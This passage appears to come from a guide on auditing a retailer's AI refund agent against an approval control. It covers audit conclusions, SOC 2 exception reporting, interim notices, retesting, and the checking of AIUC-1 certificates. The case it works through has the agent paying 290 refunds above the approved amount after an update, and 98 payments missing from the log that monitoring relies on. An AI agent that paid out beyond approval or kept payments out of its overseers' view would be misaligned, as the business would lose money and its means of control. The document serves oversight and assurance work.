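| The auditor couldn't get enough evidence | Qualified | Disclaimer |

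In a qualified conclusion, the auditor finds the control effective "except for" a stated problem. In an adverse conclusion, the auditor finds that it was not effective. In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no conclusion. A problem is pervasive if it affects many aspects of the subject or a substantial part of it.

If a retailer lost its tickets for the whole period, the auditor should give a disclaimer rather than an adverse conclusion, because nobody could tell whether supervisors had approved the refunds. Giving a disclaimer when an adverse conclusion is warranted would help the retailer. For example, if the auditor gave a disclaimer for April to June because one ticket is missing, the board might think the result was unknown, even though the other records show 290 deviations.

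The auditor and the board agreed to judge the two sub-periods separately, so R-1 gets two conclusions. The conclusion for January to March is unmodified. The random sample contained no deviations, and the upper limit is 3.2%. Seven of the refunds missing from the log lacked approval, but even if all seven dated from those months, they would add only about 0.1 percentage points.

The conclusion for April to June is adverse. The confirmed deviations alone exceed the tolerable rate, and the fault could have affected any refund after the update.

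If someone wants a single conclusion for the six months, an adverse conclusion that also describes the good result for January to March would be less likely to mislead the board than "R-1 was effective except from April to June." That wording would be accurate, but the exception would cover half the period, including every month in which the retailer used the agent's current version.

Internal auditors may use a rating scale instead. The IIA's example scale runs from satisfactory to unsatisfactory. IIA members must also acknowledge when processes are effective.

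### What the report has to disclose

The report on R-1 should contain at least the following:

- The agent and its versions, including the 1 April update, and any changes by the model's provider that the auditor couldn't rule out.
- The period and the time zone.
- The full text of R-1, its five attributes, the 5% tolerable rate and the 95% confidence level.
- How the auditor established the population, including the 98 refunds missing from the agent log and the 8 log entries without a payment.
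- The number of refunds tested in each group, and how the auditor chose them.
- Every deviation, including those in a group that met the criterion.
- The limits of the work, such as the missing ticket and the fact that an approval doesn't show whether the supervisor read the request.
- Who appointed and paid the auditor, and possibly the audit's grades of independence.

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose three further details for each record the conclusion depends on: whether the system finished producing it, which population it came from, and what the auditor excluded and why. Without these details, nobody should use the record to support conclusions about anything it doesn't cover. For example, an export that stopped after 10,000 of 12,400 refunds is good evidence only about the 10,000 it contains.

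The IIA also requires the name of the person responsible for dealing with each finding, and a planned completion date.

### How a SOC 2 report lists tests and exceptions

A Type 2 SOC 2 report has a section that sets out each control beside the auditor's test and its result. Three entries for R-1 might look like this:

| Control | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| R-1, January to March | Compared 93 refunds, drawn at random from 7,000, with their tickets and the processor's records | No exceptions noted |
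| R-1, April to June | Compared 93 refunds, drawn at random from 5,262, with their tickets and the processor's records | Exceptions noted: the agent paid 2 refunds above the approved amount, and 1 refund had no ticket |
| R-1, April to June | Read the tickets for all 340 refunds whose amount changed after approval | Exceptions noted: 290 refunds had no approval for the amount paid |

"No exceptions noted" applies only to the items the auditor tested, so the sample size matters. SOC 2 reports often state the sample size only when a test has exceptions. When the auditor finds deviations, ISAE 3402 requires the report to state how many items were tested and the number and nature of the deviations, even if the control objective was met overall.

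A SOC 2 report can list exceptions and still have an unmodified opinion, because another control may have met the same criterion. Managers' explanations of the exceptions usually go in a separate section that the auditor's opinion doesn't cover.

### The unlogged refunds as a separate finding

The 98 refunds missing from the agent log belong in a second finding, because R-1 requires approvals, not log entries. The report also lists the 7 that lacked approval as deviations from R-1.

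This finding needs its own criterion. If the retailer's policy requires the harness to log every payment, the condition is that the harness failed to log 98 of 12,400, or 0.8%. If the retailer has no such policy, the IIA allows the auditor to recommend one. The auditor shouldn't invent a rule afterwards and report that the retailer broke it.

If the auditor can't find out why the entries are missing, they should state in the finding that the cause is unknown and list what they ruled out. The effect of the missing entries is that anyone who monitors refunds through the log can't see these payments. The retailer could compare the log with the processor's records every day to find any missing entry by the next morning.

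### Management's response and disagreements

The auditor discusses the findings and recommendations with the managers concerned before issuing the report. The managers' response should state whether they accept each finding, what they will do, who will do it and by when. If they have already started to fix a problem, the IIA requires the auditor to acknowledge that. The auditor can do this without vouching for the repair by writing, for example, "The retailer reports that it installed a repair on 3 August. The auditor has not tested the repair."

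If the head of the refund desk produces an earlier approval for one of the 290, the auditor corrects the count. If she accepts the facts but calls the finding unfair, the auditor prints her response without changing the finding.

The IIA requires an established method for handling disagreements about recommendations, so that both sides can explain their positions. If the two sides disagree about the results, senior managers should help resolve the disagreement, and each side may attach a formal statement to the report.

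Managers may also decide to accept a risk. The retailer might prefer occasional overpayments to slower refunds. The auditor records who accepted the risk and why. If the head of internal audit thinks the risk exceeds what the organisation is willing to take, the IIA requires them to discuss it with senior management and, if that doesn't resolve it, with the board. The board then decides what to do.

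### Reporting before the audit ends

Some findings are too urgent to hold until the report is finished. Suppose the auditor confirms the fault in late July and expects to finish the report six weeks later. At the average rate from April to June, the agent would pay out roughly another $27,000 above the approved sums in that time.

The auditor therefore sends a short written notice to the manager responsible and the board committee. It describes what the auditor has confirmed, what is still uncertain, and how to stop the loss, for example by requiring a person to release every refund whose amount has changed. If the auditor suspects that someone at the refund desk is exploiting the fault, the notice should go only to the committee at first.

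Before the retailer repairs the agent, the auditor saves a copy of the faulty version. Otherwise, nobody could later repeat the test that identified the cause.

The IIA's *Audit Reporting* (2026) describes "no surprises" as the norm for communication during an audit. An auditor who notifies the retailer of a fault in July still includes the finding in the final report, even if the retailer repairs the fault the same day.

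### Retesting before closing a finding

When a manager says the work is complete, the auditor has a reason to retest. The IIA requires internal auditors to ask about progress, carry out follow-up assessments according to risk, and track the status of each action. Useful status labels are "open", "repaired but not retested" and "closed".

For Finding 1, the auditor first repeats the original test with a changed amount, which the system should now refuse to pay. The auditor tries this on every payment path, and tries a lower amount too.

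The auditor then checks real refunds made after the repair. The agent changed 340 amounts in 91 days, so about 105 changes would be normal in four weeks. Reading all 105 tickets would take less than 18 hours. If there are no changes, the retailer may have switched off the feature, and the auditor should find out whether anyone plans to switch it back on.

The auditor also needs to check the other recommendations, and the finding stays open until the retailer has added a changed amount to its release tests and decided what to do about the $58,000. If the retailer misses the agreed date, the IIA requires the auditor to obtain an explanation, and the head of internal audit has to decide whether the retailer has accepted too much risk by delaying.

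### Checking a certificate or summary that omits exceptions

The retailer's sales team might tell a business partner that "an independent auditor tested 186 refunds and found 98.4% compliance". The percentage is correct, because 183 of the 186 randomly drawn refunds had no exception. But the summary combines the months before and after the update, and omits the adverse conclusion and the 290 refunds.

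The partner should ask for the full report, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary, and read the auditor's conclusion and the list of exceptions before the summary. The partner can't answer these questions from a SOC 3 report, which is a short, general-use version of a SOC 2 report without the detailed tests and results.

The partner also needs to know whether the audit covered the agent it will actually use. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* recommends identifying the agent, tools, model versions and data flows, and warns that if the scope lists only "the agent", the certificate usually won't cover what the buyer uses. The vendor also chooses its own auditor, and documents alone can satisfy some of AIUC-1's controls, so a buyer should ask which controls the auditor saw working and which had only a written policy.

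If the retailer refuses to share the exceptions, the partner can ask in writing whether the conclusion was unmodified, how many deviations the auditor found in each test, and which findings remain open. If the retailer won't answer these narrower questions either, it has given the partner no evidence that R-1 works.
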